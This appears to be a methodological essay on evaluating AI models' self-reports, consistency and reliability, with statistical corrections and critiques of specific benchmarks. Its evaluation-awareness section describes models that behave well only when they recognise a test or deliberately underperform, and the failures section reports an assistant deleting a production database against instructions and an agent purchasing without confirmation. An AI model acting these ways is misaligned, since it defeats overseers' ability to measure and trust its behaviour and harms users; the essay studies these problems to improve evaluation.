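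Hughes and Nguyen (2026), in *Triangulating Evidence for Machine Consciousness Claims*, asked GPT-5.2 Pro three questions about itself, each in five wordings. They scored every answer from 0 to 1 for being specific, acknowledging uncertainty and being coherent. The robustness score for a question is the mean score m minus a penalty for variation between wordings, where v is the variance:

r = m − 0.7 × √v

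For one question, m was 0.867 and v was 0.0194, so r was 0.77. The average over the three questions was 0.80. Asking the model to role-play a fully conscious entity lowered the score by only 0.01.

These scores don't show that the descriptions were consistent. A model could get full marks for claiming to remember earlier conversations in one answer and denying it in the next, if each answer was specific, cautious and coherent. GPT-5.2 Pro also failed all four of the study's disturbance tests, including one where the prompt pushed it to exaggerate or play down its account of itself. The results are preliminary because GPT-5.2 Pro scored its own answers. A better test would have people extract the claims from each answer and count contradictions between wordings. The same method works across languages if the raters can read the languages being compared.

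Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the documents it publishes with new models, cover how stable models' statements about their own circumstances are. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1's ratings of its own sentiment were highly consistent across repeated interviews. *Section 5*, an outside summary of the card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Mythos Preview gave the most consistent answers of seven model generations and was least influenced by leading interviewers. The independent assessment described in *Eleos AI Research* also found Mythos Preview significantly less suggestible than Claude Opus 4 when asked about its circumstances.

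But training can make an answer stable without making it true. In the interviews, Mythos 5.1's answers often included the caveat that they might be positive only because of its training. In *Claude Opus 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's welfare results for that model on related grounds, because he thinks the model is better at giving the right answers to test questions.

An experiment with open-weight models supports the idea that training stabilises self-description. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave personality questionnaires to six models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. After this training, the models' answers varied 40% less on the Big Five, a standard set of broad personality traits, and 45% less on self-regulation.

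### What a system says it would do and what it does

To compare words with actions, the tester asks what a system would do in a situation and then puts it in that situation. Han and colleagues did this with 12 assistant-trained models, comparing their questionnaire answers with their behaviour in tasks adapted from psychology. In the sycophancy task, for example, a model responded to a moral dilemma and then was given it again with a user's opposing opinion.

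Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction that research on people predicts, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Telling a model to be agreeable strongly raised its self-reported agreeableness but had no detectable effect on its sycophancy.

Broad traits are a weak basis for this test, because they rarely correlate above 0.20 with specific behaviour even in people. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) therefore asked 11 models about the particular behaviour it was about to test, and varied whether the questions and the task came in the same conversation. The table gives the correlation between what the models said and what they did for three of the behaviours.

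| Behaviour | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |

When models answered the questions and did the task in the same conversation, the average correlation between their answers and their behaviour was 0.40, which is within the range found in people. Across separate conversations, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation overall. The models' statements about sycophancy were fairly similar in both settings, but their behaviour in one setting was unrelated to their behaviour in the other. The questions had influenced the behaviour, since models tended to adopt whatever policy they were asked to evaluate. A tester who wants to predict behaviour in real use should therefore ask the questions and run the task in separate conversations.

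What a model says about itself can also match its behaviour because it knows how AI assistants generally behave. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested for this in *Strangers to Themselves*, using nine behavioural evaluations and 12 model versions. Each model predicted how often it would behave a certain way under different conditions, such as how often it would abandon a correct answer under pressure in each of several exam subjects. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions had a correlation of 0.04 with their behaviour. The next table shows the results when the models saw the actual test questions, and the results of a prediction made without asking any model.

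| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's answers about itself | 0.24 |
| The model's answers about capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The self-reports therefore added little information specific to the model, and they were biased. When models had only the description, they estimated their own rate of harmful behaviour to be 15 percentage points lower than that of AI agents in general. Frontier models showed no detectable improvement in predicting themselves, although the data are consistent with a small one.

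This is compatible with Binder and colleagues' results on self-prediction, which concerned single responses that a model may be able to simulate internally. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that no single run of the network represents how often a model behaves a certain way across many situations.

A model's stated preferences can be consistent with one another and still predict its behaviour poorly. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), which is about this gap, seven models chose between pairs of outcomes, and one ranking per model and topic predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) tests for the gap in economic games by using preferences from a separate task to predict a model's choices. It compares predictions with choices only in the final round, where a model has no later moves to plan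 for, so differences in planning can't explain a mismatch. The predictions were most consistently wrong about the model's own payoff.

Results also depend on how the tester scores behaviour. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) reports that all 25 models tested rated themselves below 4 on a seven-point scale of impulsiveness, while most acted impulsively in more than half of the scenarios. This comparison alone is weak evidence that self-ratings and behaviour differ, because the midpoint of a rating scale may not be equivalent to half of a set of scenarios. The stronger evidence is that the self-ratings often failed to predict which models acted more impulsively than others.

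Using a language model as the judge can make self-reports seem more accurate than they are. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), self-reports on a trait related to helpfulness correlated at 0.53 with language models' ratings, but at only 0.18 with people's ratings of the same samples.

### What a system claims it can do

Self-Boundary Consistency is a proposed evaluation of whether a system gives a stable account of its abilities and limits. Some prompts reword a question about an ability, others put the system in a false role, and others assert something false about what it can do. A trial run on three small open-weight models gave these scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

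| Type of prompt | Phi-3-mini | Qwen2.5-3B | TinyLlama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded question: "Are you able to look things up online right now?" | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| False role: "As a system with admin access…" | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| False premise: "Since you can browse the web…" | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.59 |

Qwen did best on all three, but the overall averages for Phi (0.56) and TinyLlama (0.57) are too close to rank those two without repeated runs. An automatic scoring method that used text patterns and a small model made many mistakes, so a larger model rescored the answers. A manual check of a sample then found no errors.

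The main weakness is that the prompts all test whether the system sticks to one account of its limits. A model that habitually denies being able to browse would do well on all three types, but its denials would be false once someone connected a search tool. In one sample conversation, the user asks the model to assume it can browse and then asks about the weather. The model gets full marks for refusing to answer even hypothetically, although it could reasonably have given a forecast and made clear that it was invented.

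Change pairs would fix this. The tester asks the same question with and without the tool in the scaffold and checks each answer against the list of available tools. The shop's agent should claim to be able to issue refunds only when it has a refund tool, whatever wording or role the prompt uses. The tester could then give the agent a refund to process and check whether its behavior matches its answer.

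### Whether behaviour in a test carries over to real use

A test is also a context, and it generally shouldn't change how a system behaves. But a model with evaluation awareness, meaning it recognizes that it is being tested, could behave differently during the test.

Suppose two agents each break a rule in 2% of test runs. Agent A behaves the same way everywhere, so it also breaks a rule in 2% of real runs. Agent B recognises 80% of the tests. It never breaks a rule when it thinks it is being tested, but does so in 10% of all other runs. Its rate in tests is therefore 0.2 × 10%, or 2%. If it mistakes 10% of real runs for tests, its rate in real use is 0.9 × 10%, or 9%, which is more than four times agent A's rate despite their identical test scores.

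A model can also do worse in a test than outside it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out that a model might behave badly in a test because it recognises that its actions have no real consequences, or deliberately underperform on a test of its abilities.

Researchers measure evaluation awareness in three main ways. They can search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being in a test, but this misses any recognition that the model doesn't write down. They can look for a signal in its activations, which requires access to the network. Or they can show the model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test. Asking works with any model, but a model that recognises a test when asked might not do so unprompted.

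EvalDetectBench uses the last method on 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The model being measured answers up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether the request comes from a real need. The transcript's score is the share of answers that point to a test. The AUROC here is the chance that a test transcript gets a higher score than a real one. Across 12 models, it ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6.

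Some of that success may come from cues that have little to do with recognising a test. About 76% of the test transcripts are chats, compared with 56% of the real ones. A rule that labels every chat a test and every agent run real would therefore have an AUROC of about 0.60, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. Writing style also affects the scores. Li and colleagues found that every model they used as a judge rated transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. The identity of the model that wrote a real transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, so the researchers recommend using real transcripts from the same model family as the model being tested.

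Training can make models mention tests more often. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the rate of such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental training run. The rate in released models may differ. Li and colleagues cite a larger rise, from 20% to 80%, over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models, and that its activations largely distinguished tests from real use. The effects on its behaviour had so far been modest. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported significant rates of test awareness that the model didn't always put into words, so a low rate of such remarks doesn't show that a model is unaware of being tested.

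Recognising a test affects a model's score only if it changes the model's behaviour, and a paired test can measure that change. The tester runs the same task with and without signs of a test, such as placeholder names or an unrealistically tidy set of files, and expects the same behaviour. With an open-weight model, the tester can also strengthen or suppress the internal activity associated with evaluation awareness. Several studies reviewed by Li and colleagues found that this changes safety-relevant behaviour. As with concept injection, the tester needs to compare the results with the effects of random patterns.

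### Is there a single self to be consistent?

One objection to all these tests is that a language model has no single self whose answers ought to agree. The same network can play many characters, and companies give it different instructions and tools. Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.8 Part 2*, distinguishes between the underlying model, a particular instance of it and the assistant persona. A contradiction between two personas does not necessarily mean that either is wrong. Kocielnik and colleagues also conclude that a model's apparent dispositions are context-dependent links between words and behaviour.

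People rely on stable behaviour whether or not there is a self behind it. A customer promised a refund on Monday will expect the shop's agent to honour it on Tuesday. She has no reason to care whether a new instance of the model is handling her request, and the shop can be held to the promise either way.

The objection is strong against conclusions about "the model's preferences" that average over many personas. It applies much less to tests of a specific behavior that should stay consistent, such as an agent's refund decisions under a given set of instructions. But this doesn't justify every consistency test. If the agent tells one customer that it enjoys its work and another that it has no feelings about it, the difference doesn't affect either customer's refund. Those answers need to be consistent only if somebody plans to use them as evidence, as Anthropic does in its welfare assessments.

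## Comparing the results with task-completion scores

A new score is worth paying for only if it gives a buyer information that task accuracy doesn't. A tester can check this in three ways, and each supports a different conclusion.

| Finding | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The score has a low correlation with general capability | The score doesn't just rank systems by capability | Whether it measures anything, since random numbers would also have a low correlation |
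| Systems of equal accuracy repeatedly get different scores | The score separates systems that accuracy can't | Whether the difference matters to anyone |
| Adding the score to accuracy improves predictions of failures in use | The score is useful for that job | Why it works, and whether it would work elsewhere |

### Overlap with general capability

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a new benchmark may only repeat a familiar ranking. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured this overlap for safety benchmarks, and their method also suits tests of self-monitoring and stability:

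1. Run a set of models on ordinary capability benchmarks. Ren and colleagues used 12, including tests of mathematics, medicine and common sense.
2. Rescale each benchmark's scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
3. Use principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of these scores on which the models differ most. A model's value on this sum is its capability score.
4. Calculate the Spearman correlation between the capability scores and the new benchmark's scores. It compares rankings, and is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

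For 26 chat models, a single capability score captured 70.8% of the variation across the 12 benchmarks. MT-Bench, which had been used to measure how well models meet human preferences, correlated at 0.79 with that score. Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so MT-Bench was about as good a capability test as any of them. Ren and colleagues treat a correlation below 0.4 as low, but add that a low correlation is weak evidence about a benchmark's quality.

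A high correlation with task-completion scores is a problem only for a benchmark that claims to measure something else. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.86 between its total score and the average of 11 other benchmarks, and counts this as validation because the total is supposed to reflect general ability. However, scores on one set of picture puzzles included in the total were almost unrelated to the 11-benchmark average (a correlation of 0.09) but closely related to scores on ARC-AGI-2, another test of visual reasoning (0.87). The ARC-AGI-2 figure comes from only six models.

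A safety benchmark's correlation with capability can depend on how the benchmark is scored. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined R-Judge, in which a model judges whether recorded agent runs were safe. Balanced accuracy on R-Judge is the average of the share of safe runs judged safe and the share of unsafe runs judged unsafe. Across 20 models, it had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Counting only the safe runs reduced the correlation to 0.16. However, a model that calls every run safe gets a perfect score under this second rule. The lower correlation may therefore reflect how readily models call runs safe, so it is not a reason to prefer the second rule.

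The correlation of 0.16 had been 0.85 when the study covered nine models. With so few models, a correlation of 0.85 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 0.97, which is too wide to support strong conclusions. Another correlation in the same study, between the safe-run score and a test of refusing harmful tasks, went from −0.64 with seven models to 0.02 with 18. *Safety, or Just Capability?* acknowledges an early interpretation of the negative correlation as a trade-off, which the larger sample didn't support.

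### Agreement with tests of the same property

A self-monitoring test should also agree more closely with other self-monitoring tests than with tests of reasoning. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked for this pattern in 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They grouped the benchmarks into four capability concepts and seven safety concepts, based on what each benchmark was supposed to measure.

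Safety benchmarks with the same label often correlated weakly with one another. Capability benchmarks correlated about as strongly across labels as within them, so these benchmarks may not measure "knowledge" and "reasoning" as separate things. Some benchmarks correlated more strongly with others that used the same answer format than with others on the same concept. The accuracy score of BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks.

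Weak agreement between two benchmarks doesn't by itself show that either is wrong. They may define a broad term such as "bias" differently and both measure what they were designed to measure. That explanation is less plausible for MIRROR's five ways of measuring confidence, which barely agreed even though they were all supposed to show which questions are hard for a model.

Desai and colleagues also compared benchmarks using answers to individual questions, which helps when a tester has many questions but few models. They used a standard model from educational testing:

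P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

They fitted it to each pair of benchmarks twice, once with a single ability per model and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. Then they predicted the 20% of answers they had held back. If separate abilities predict those answers no better, one ability describes both benchmarks just as well. A tester could pair a self-monitoring benchmark with a reasoning benchmark this way if each item is scored right or wrong. The method assumes that each benchmark measures one thing, so a poor fit calls for a closer look but doesn't prove that a benchmark is invalid.

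### How accuracy limits consistency

Rabanser and colleagues describe their reliability measures as independent of raw accuracy, but outcome consistency isn't fully independent. If an agent succeeds 95% of the time on every task, its outcome consistency is:

(2 × 0.95 − 1)² = 0.81

This agent's failures are completely unpredictable, yet it scores 0.81 on outcome consistency. More generally, an agent with average accuracy a can't score lower than (2a − 1)². It gets that minimum score when its success rate is the same on every task, and a score of 1 when it always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on the rest.

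| Average accuracy | Lowest possible outcome consistency |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.64 |
| 95% | 0.81 |
| 99% | 0.96 |

The table also applies to low success rates, so an agent that succeeds 5% of the time can't score below 0.81, just like one that succeeds 95% of the time. The least accurate agent on the Princeton tracker scores 0.80, but any agent with its 16.7% accuracy would score at least 0.44.

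The dependence remains because the formula divides the variance of each task's results by 0.25, the largest value it can have at any accuracy. A tester can remove it by measuring how far an agent's outcome consistency, C, rises above the minimum for its accuracy:

adjusted consistency = (C − (2a − 1)²) / (1 − (2a − 1)²)

Suppose two agents both average 95%. One fails the same 5% of tasks every time, so its C and adjusted consistency are both 1. The other has a 95% chance on every task, so its C is 0.81 and its adjusted consistency is 0. The agents look fairly similar by raw score. With only five attempts per task, the second agent's adjusted score would average about 0.2, because small samples inflate it as they do the raw score. Scores are therefore comparable only between agents tested on the same tasks with the same number of attempts.

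### Does enough capability make reliability scores redundant?

An agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, and it would be perfectly calibrated if it stated 100% confidence every time. A critic could conclude that developers should focus only on accuracy, since reliability would improve as a result.

Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect agent. They compare it to fairness in classifiers, since a classifier that never makes a mistake can't make more mistakes about one group than another. But they argue that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as agents improve. As long as agents make mistakes, two with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways.

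The reply is convincing for agents of moderate accuracy, because at 80% accuracy outcome consistency can be anywhere from 0.36 to 1. It is less convincing for a company whose agent does one fixed job. A harder benchmark doesn't make the online shop's requests any harder, and once its agent handles 99% of them correctly, raw consistency can vary only between 0.96 and 1.

Robustness is a better reason to keep separate measures. An agent can get every task right in its original wording and fail when a customer makes a typo, so even perfect benchmark accuracy doesn't guarantee robustness. The severity of failures also matters, even when accuracy is high.

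In the Princeton results, reliability improved moderately with accuracy on tau-bench and less on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that reliability is harder to achieve in GAIA's less structured environment. Two benchmarks are too few to establish that, but the difference is a good reason to measure both accuracy and reliability on tasks like those the agent will face.

### Accuracy at different success rates

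Task results also depend on how reliable the user requires the agent to be. Longer tasks are usually harder, so a tester can report an agent's time horizon, the task length at which its success rate falls to a chosen level. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In an invented example, two agents both have a 50% horizon of four hours, but the success rate of one falls more gradually as tasks get longer.

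| Success rate required | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| 80% | 1 hour | 15 minutes |
| 95% | 13 minutes | 40 seconds |

Someone who reviews every result and can discard the bad ones might see little difference between these agents on four-hour tasks. A company that needs 80% success can give agent A tasks four times as long as it can give agent B. An average over the whole benchmark could hide this difference, because agent B makes up for its failures on short tasks by doing better on tasks longer than four hours.

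An 80% horizon still isn't a measure of consistency, which the tester can find only by repeating the tasks.

### AwarenessBench and the claim of a distinct ability

*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that "awareness", meaning the ability to represent and use information about something, is distinct from capability. It tests 15 functions, in four groups, on 18 models released between March 2024 and August 2025. Newer systems have since overtaken these models.

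| Group | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Metacognition | List the conditions it used to solve a problem, state its confidence, rate itself on a questionnaire |
| Self-awareness | Judge whether it can answer a question, recognise what an AI can't do, recognise its own writing, give stable answers about its preferences |
| Social awareness | Work out other people's beliefs, implied meanings, cultural norms and social cues |
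| Situational awareness | Identify causes, recognise misuse, plan, and tell whether a text comes from training, testing or real use |

The benchmark has about 7,000 different questions, or 14,381 items counting repeated trials of the same question. Each function gets a score from 0 to 100, and each group counts for a quarter of the total. Totals ranged from 45.8 to 66.1, with Gemini 2.5 Pro first, DeepSeek R1 second and GPT-5 Thinking third. All the models beat random guessing on most functions.

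**The human comparison.** Li and colleagues gave 153 of the questions to 36 people, in three groups of 12.

| Who took the test | Total score |
|---|---|
| Best model | 66.8 |
| Engineers | 66.7 |
| PhD students | 65.8 |
| High-school students | 62.7 |
| Median model | 57.9 |

The paper concludes that the best model surpasses the human averages. The model's lead over the engineers is 0.1 points, which is far too small to be meaningful with a sample of 12 engineers.

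People also didn't take the whole test, as two of the four self-awareness functions had no human version. For a third, recognising one's own writing, Li and colleagues gave every human group 100% because three people in a pilot had made no mistakes. The human self-awareness score therefore averages one measured result and one assumed perfect score. The weakest human group beat the median model by 50.6% on self-awareness, but the assumed score could account for much of that lead.

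The 18.1% human lead in metacognition doesn't have this problem, although it includes people's ratings of themselves. The median model's reported 26.9% lead over the best human group in social awareness is hard to accept, because Li and colleagues also state that the median model beat people on only one individual function, which belongs to situational awareness.

Models with higher totals tended to do worse at listing the conditions used to solve a problem and at giving stable answers about preferences. These negative correlations are notable because both functions count towards the total and would normally tend to rise with it. Li and colleagues take them as evidence that current training leaves self-monitoring and a stable self-image comparatively weak. The way they scored these functions suggests other explanations.

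In the first task, the model solves a word problem with 8 to 12 conditions, at least one of them irrelevant, and then lists the conditions it used. The score compares its list R with the list G of conditions that the problem requires:

F1 = 2 × (number of conditions in both lists) / (length of G + length of R)

If a problem requires six conditions and the model lists those six plus two irrelevant ones, it scores 12/14, or 0.86. But G doesn't record what the model used, so a model that considered an irrelevant condition and reported it would lose points. Li and colleagues also scored each model only on the problems it had solved, so a stronger model's score may include explanations of hard problems that a weaker model failed. Comparing models only on problems they all solved would show whether the decline is real.

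In the second task, each model answers 52 questions, such as "What is your favorite flower?", ten times in separate sessions. Its score on a question is Simpson's index, the sum of the squares of each answer's share. A model that names roses six times and lilies four times scores 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and one that names roses every time scores 1.

A model scores higher on this measure for repeating an answer, whether or not the answer is true. One that always names roses as its favourite flower scores higher than one that sometimes names roses and sometimes answers that it has no favourite, although the second model's answers may describe it more accurately. More random sampling would also lower the score, even if the way the model describes itself had not changed.

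Li and colleagues argue that awareness is distinct from capability because some models do about equally well on a general benchmark but differ in total awareness. For example, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B have nearly the same rating in Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. An appendix table gives awareness scores of 61.2 for R1 and 44.2 for Qwen, though it seems to cover only the 11 functions on which people were also tested.

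| Group in the appendix table | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3-235B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metacognition | 59.7 | 55.6 | 4.1 |
| Self-awareness | 57.3 | 28.3 | 29.1 |
| Social awareness | 57.8 | 45.4 | 12.4 |
| Situational awareness | 69.9 | 47.4 | 22.5 |

The two models barely differ in metacognition. They differ much more in situational awareness, but that category includes planning and identifying causes, which most people would call reasoning. Two models with equal Chatbot Arena ratings can easily differ in reasoning, so reasoning could explain that part of the gap without a separate ability called awareness.

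The self-awareness gap seems to come from one function, judging whether the model can answer a question. A model scores when it claims to know the answer and gets it right, or denies knowing it and gets it wrong. If it always claims to know, its score equals its accuracy, so a model that gets 50% right outscores one that gets 30% right even though neither has shown any self-knowledge. In addition, almost half of the questions come from GPQA-Diamond, a part of GPQA that Li and colleagues use elsewhere to measure reasoning. The awareness score therefore partly measures the capability it is supposed to be distinct from.

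Li and colleagues also report that more advanced models generally scored higher overall. This doesn't refute their claim, since two abilities can rise together and still be different, but it makes the size of the overlap important. Measuring the overlap would take more than a few pairs of similar models, and could be done by applying Ren and colleagues' method to each function separately.

Metacognition provides the best support for a distinct ability. Its correlation with situational awareness across the 18 models, calculated from the appendix table, is only about 0.3. With so few models, though, the true value could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7. In addition, a third of the metacognition score comes from a questionnaire with 18 statements, such as one about recognising and accepting one's limitations. Li and colleagues treat higher self-ratings as evidence of better metacognition,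 but a model can rate itself highly without being good at monitoring itself. Variation in self-praise that is unrelated to capability would lower the score's correlation with capability and make metacognition look more distinct than it is.

### Predicting failures in use

A score that measures something other than capability may still not be useful to a buyer. Rabanser and colleagues looked for a practical benefit by reviewing three public failures. Replit's coding assistant deleted a company's production database against instructions, OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. They matched each failure with measures that might have given a warning, such as calibration for the chatbot and rule-breaking for Operator, and concluded that systematic testing could have identified all three problems before release.

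This is a reasonable argument for running such tests, but it doesn't show that they predict failures. With twelve measures to choose from, it is easy to find one that fits a failure after it has happened. The comparison also gives no scores for the three systems and includes no systems that would have scored badly but caused no trouble.

A predictive test records the scores before anyone knows the outcomes. Suppose the online shop receives 10,000 requests a month and its agent fails 400 of them. The shop first ranks the requests by risk in two ways. One ranking uses only the agent's test accuracy on each type of request, and the other also uses the agent's confidence in each run. Staff then check all the outcomes and count the failures among the 1,000 riskiest requests in each ranking.

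| How the shop picks 1,000 requests | Failures among them |
|---|---|
| At random | 40 |
| Test accuracy by type of request | 120 |
| Test accuracy and the agent's confidence | 200 |

Using the agent's confidence along with accuracy catches 80 more failures than using accuracy alone. Compared with the random choice, the gain from confidence would have appeared to be 160, but the shop could have found half of those without it. The shop should choose how to combine accuracy and confidence using one month's data and test the combination on the next month's, because a rule adjusted to past failures will always look good on those failures.

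This works for confidence because each request is a separate test. A score such as consistency or robustness describes the whole agent, so a shop with three agents has only three cases to learn from. Upreti and colleagues' untested hypothesis about their five-part profiles has this problem, so testing it would take many agents, probably from many companies, and a shared definition of failure.

During the trial, the shop shouldn't act on the confidence scores. If staff take over the requests with the lowest confidence, they will prevent many of the agent's failures, and useful warnings will look like false alarms.

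## Checking the benchmark for measurement errors

A benchmark can target a worthwhile property and still measure it inaccurately. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. It also found that 53.4% gave evidence of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. These percentages depend partly on the reviewers' judgment. When two reviewers coded the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

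An audit can start with errors that are visible in the recorded results alone. Other errors can be found only by reading what the agent did.

### Too few runs

Outcome consistency averages (2p − 1)² over tasks, but the tester doesn't know p, the agent's chance of success on a task, and has to use p̂, the share of K attempts that succeeded. An agent with an even chance can't succeed in exactly half of five attempts, so p̂ is always too high or too low, and squaring makes both kinds of miss raise the score. On average, the estimate is:

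E[(2p̂ − 1)²] = (2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K

This follows because the average of a quantity's square equals the square of its average plus its variance. The average of 2p̂ − 1 is 2p − 1. The variance of p̂ over K independent attempts is p(1 − p)/K, and doubling p̂ multiplies the variance by four, so the variance of 2p̂ − 1 is 4p(1 − p)/K.

The bias is 4p(1 − p)/K. It is 0 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails, and is largest, at 1/K, for an agent with an even chance of success. That agent has a true consistency of 0 but scores 0.2 on average with five attempts and 0.05 with 20.

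The formula in effect compares every attempt with every attempt, including itself, and an attempt always agrees with itself. Leaving out those self-comparisons removes the bias. If C is the uncorrected score:

corrected consistency = (K × C − 1) / (K − 1)

| Result of five attempts | How often an agent with an even chance gets it | Uncorrected score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 6.25% | 1 | 1 |
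| One differs | 31.25% | 0.36 | 0.2 |
| Three against two | 62.5% | 0.04 | −0.2 |
| Average | | 0.2 | 0 |

The tester should keep the negative values for single tasks. Replacing them with 0 would push this agent's average back up to 0.125.

The Princeton tracker uses the uncorrected formula with five attempts, so its median of 0.70 corresponds to a corrected value of about 0.63. The correction doesn't change the ranking of agents that all had five attempts, but it matters when comparing them with agents that had three or ten.

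Even a corrected score is uncertain, because another set of tasks would have given a different one. Resampling the tasks shows by how much:

1. Calculate the corrected score for each task.
2. Draw tasks at random until the sample is as large as the original set, putting each task back after drawing it. Some tasks will appear twice and others not at all.
3. Average the scores in the sample.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the averages is the interval.

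Suppose a hypothetical agent makes five attempts at each of 26 tasks. It gets the same result every time on 13 tasks, a four-to-one split on eight, and a three-to-two split on five. Its corrected consistency is 0.52, with an interval from about 0.33 to 0.71. Most of the uncertainty comes from differences between tasks, so the tester needs more tasks to narrow this interval, and extra attempts would barely help.

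It's a mistake to resample the attempts within a task as well, because a duplicated attempt always matches its copy, which reintroduces the bias. To compare two agents, the tester draws the same tasks for both in each resample and calculates the difference. Readers should also check what the error bars on a chart mean. Those in the Princeton study extend one standard error on each side, about half the width of a 95% interval.

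### Wrong answer keys

Cuadron and colleagues at Amazon found errors in tau-bench's airline tasks, which led Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton to leave out 24 of the 50 tasks. The Princeton team also compared results on all 50 tasks with those on the remaining 26. Accuracy was higher on the smaller set, and measured calibration improved more clearly than the other reliability measures.

A faulty answer key can mark a correct, confident answer as a confident error, so fixing the key can improve agents' calibration scores even if they are no better at judging themselves. If an agent states 90% confidence on every task and succeeds on 90% of those with sound keys, its calibration error should be 0. If half of the tasks have keys that reject every answer, its measured accuracy falls to 45% and its calibration error rises to 0.45.

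Consistency and robustness didn't reliably improve on the smaller set, which may be because of how they are calculated. An agent fails an impossible task every time, which counts as perfect consistency. If its consistency is 0.6 on the sound tasks and half of all tasks are impossible, its overall score is 0.8. The robustness ratio doesn't change, because impossible tasks add no successes with or without a perturbation. A faulty answer key can therefore make an agent look both worse calibrated and more consistent.

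In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) audited the same 50 tasks before they knew of the Amazon audit. They looked first at tasks that agents almost never passed and tasks that more capable agents failed relatively often. Stronger agents should do better on a hard but fair task, so worse results from them suggest a fault in the task.

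They found 25 faulty tasks. In nine, the expected actions contradicted the airline's written policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors, such as a passenger whose name didn't match the database. A script that carries out the expected actions would still pass the nine tasks that contradict the policy, because the scoring relies on those same actions. To find these errors, someone has to compare the expected actions with the policy.

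The two audits agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks. Of the 26 tasks that the Princeton study kept as sound, Kirgis and colleagues judged five to be faulty, so a careful tester would report results with and without the disputed tasks.

Removing the 25 faulty tasks raised average pass^5 across 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies that pass^5 on those tasks averaged only about 1.6%. But removing tasks that agents usually fail raises the score whether or not the answer key is wrong. The rubric that Kirgis and colleagues wrote for automated checking also excludes every run that passed, so it can't be used to find keys that accept bad work. It's safer to judge each task before looking at the agents' results on it, and to check a sample of passing runs by the same rules.

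### Unreliable model judges

Kirgis and colleagues also had two models audit the tasks. GPT-5 found 23 of the 25 faulty tasks but also flagged 12 of the 25 sound ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 24 faulty tasks and flagged 9 sound ones. These figures may overstate the models' accuracy, because the people who made the final decisions started from an automated set of flags.

False alarms distort a benchmark's results most when the behaviour it measures is rare. In a hypothetical example, a judge catches 90% of the runs in which an agent breaks a rule and wrongly flags 3% of the rest.

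| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| True share of runs with a broken rule | 2% | 6% |
| Share that the judge flags | 4.7% | 8.2% |

Agent B breaks rules three times as often as agent A, but the judge flags it less than twice as often. More than half of agent A's flags are false. If the tester knows both of the judge's rates, the true share can be recovered:

corrected share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

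For agent A, this is (0.047 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03), or about 2%.

To estimate the judge's rates of false alarms and missed violations, people label samples of flagged and unflagged runs without seeing its verdicts. The tester then weights the two samples by how common flagged and unflagged runs are overall. Checking only flagged runs would reveal false alarms but not missed violations. The tester should estimate the rates separately for each agent, because a judge may be more lenient towards writing that resembles its own.

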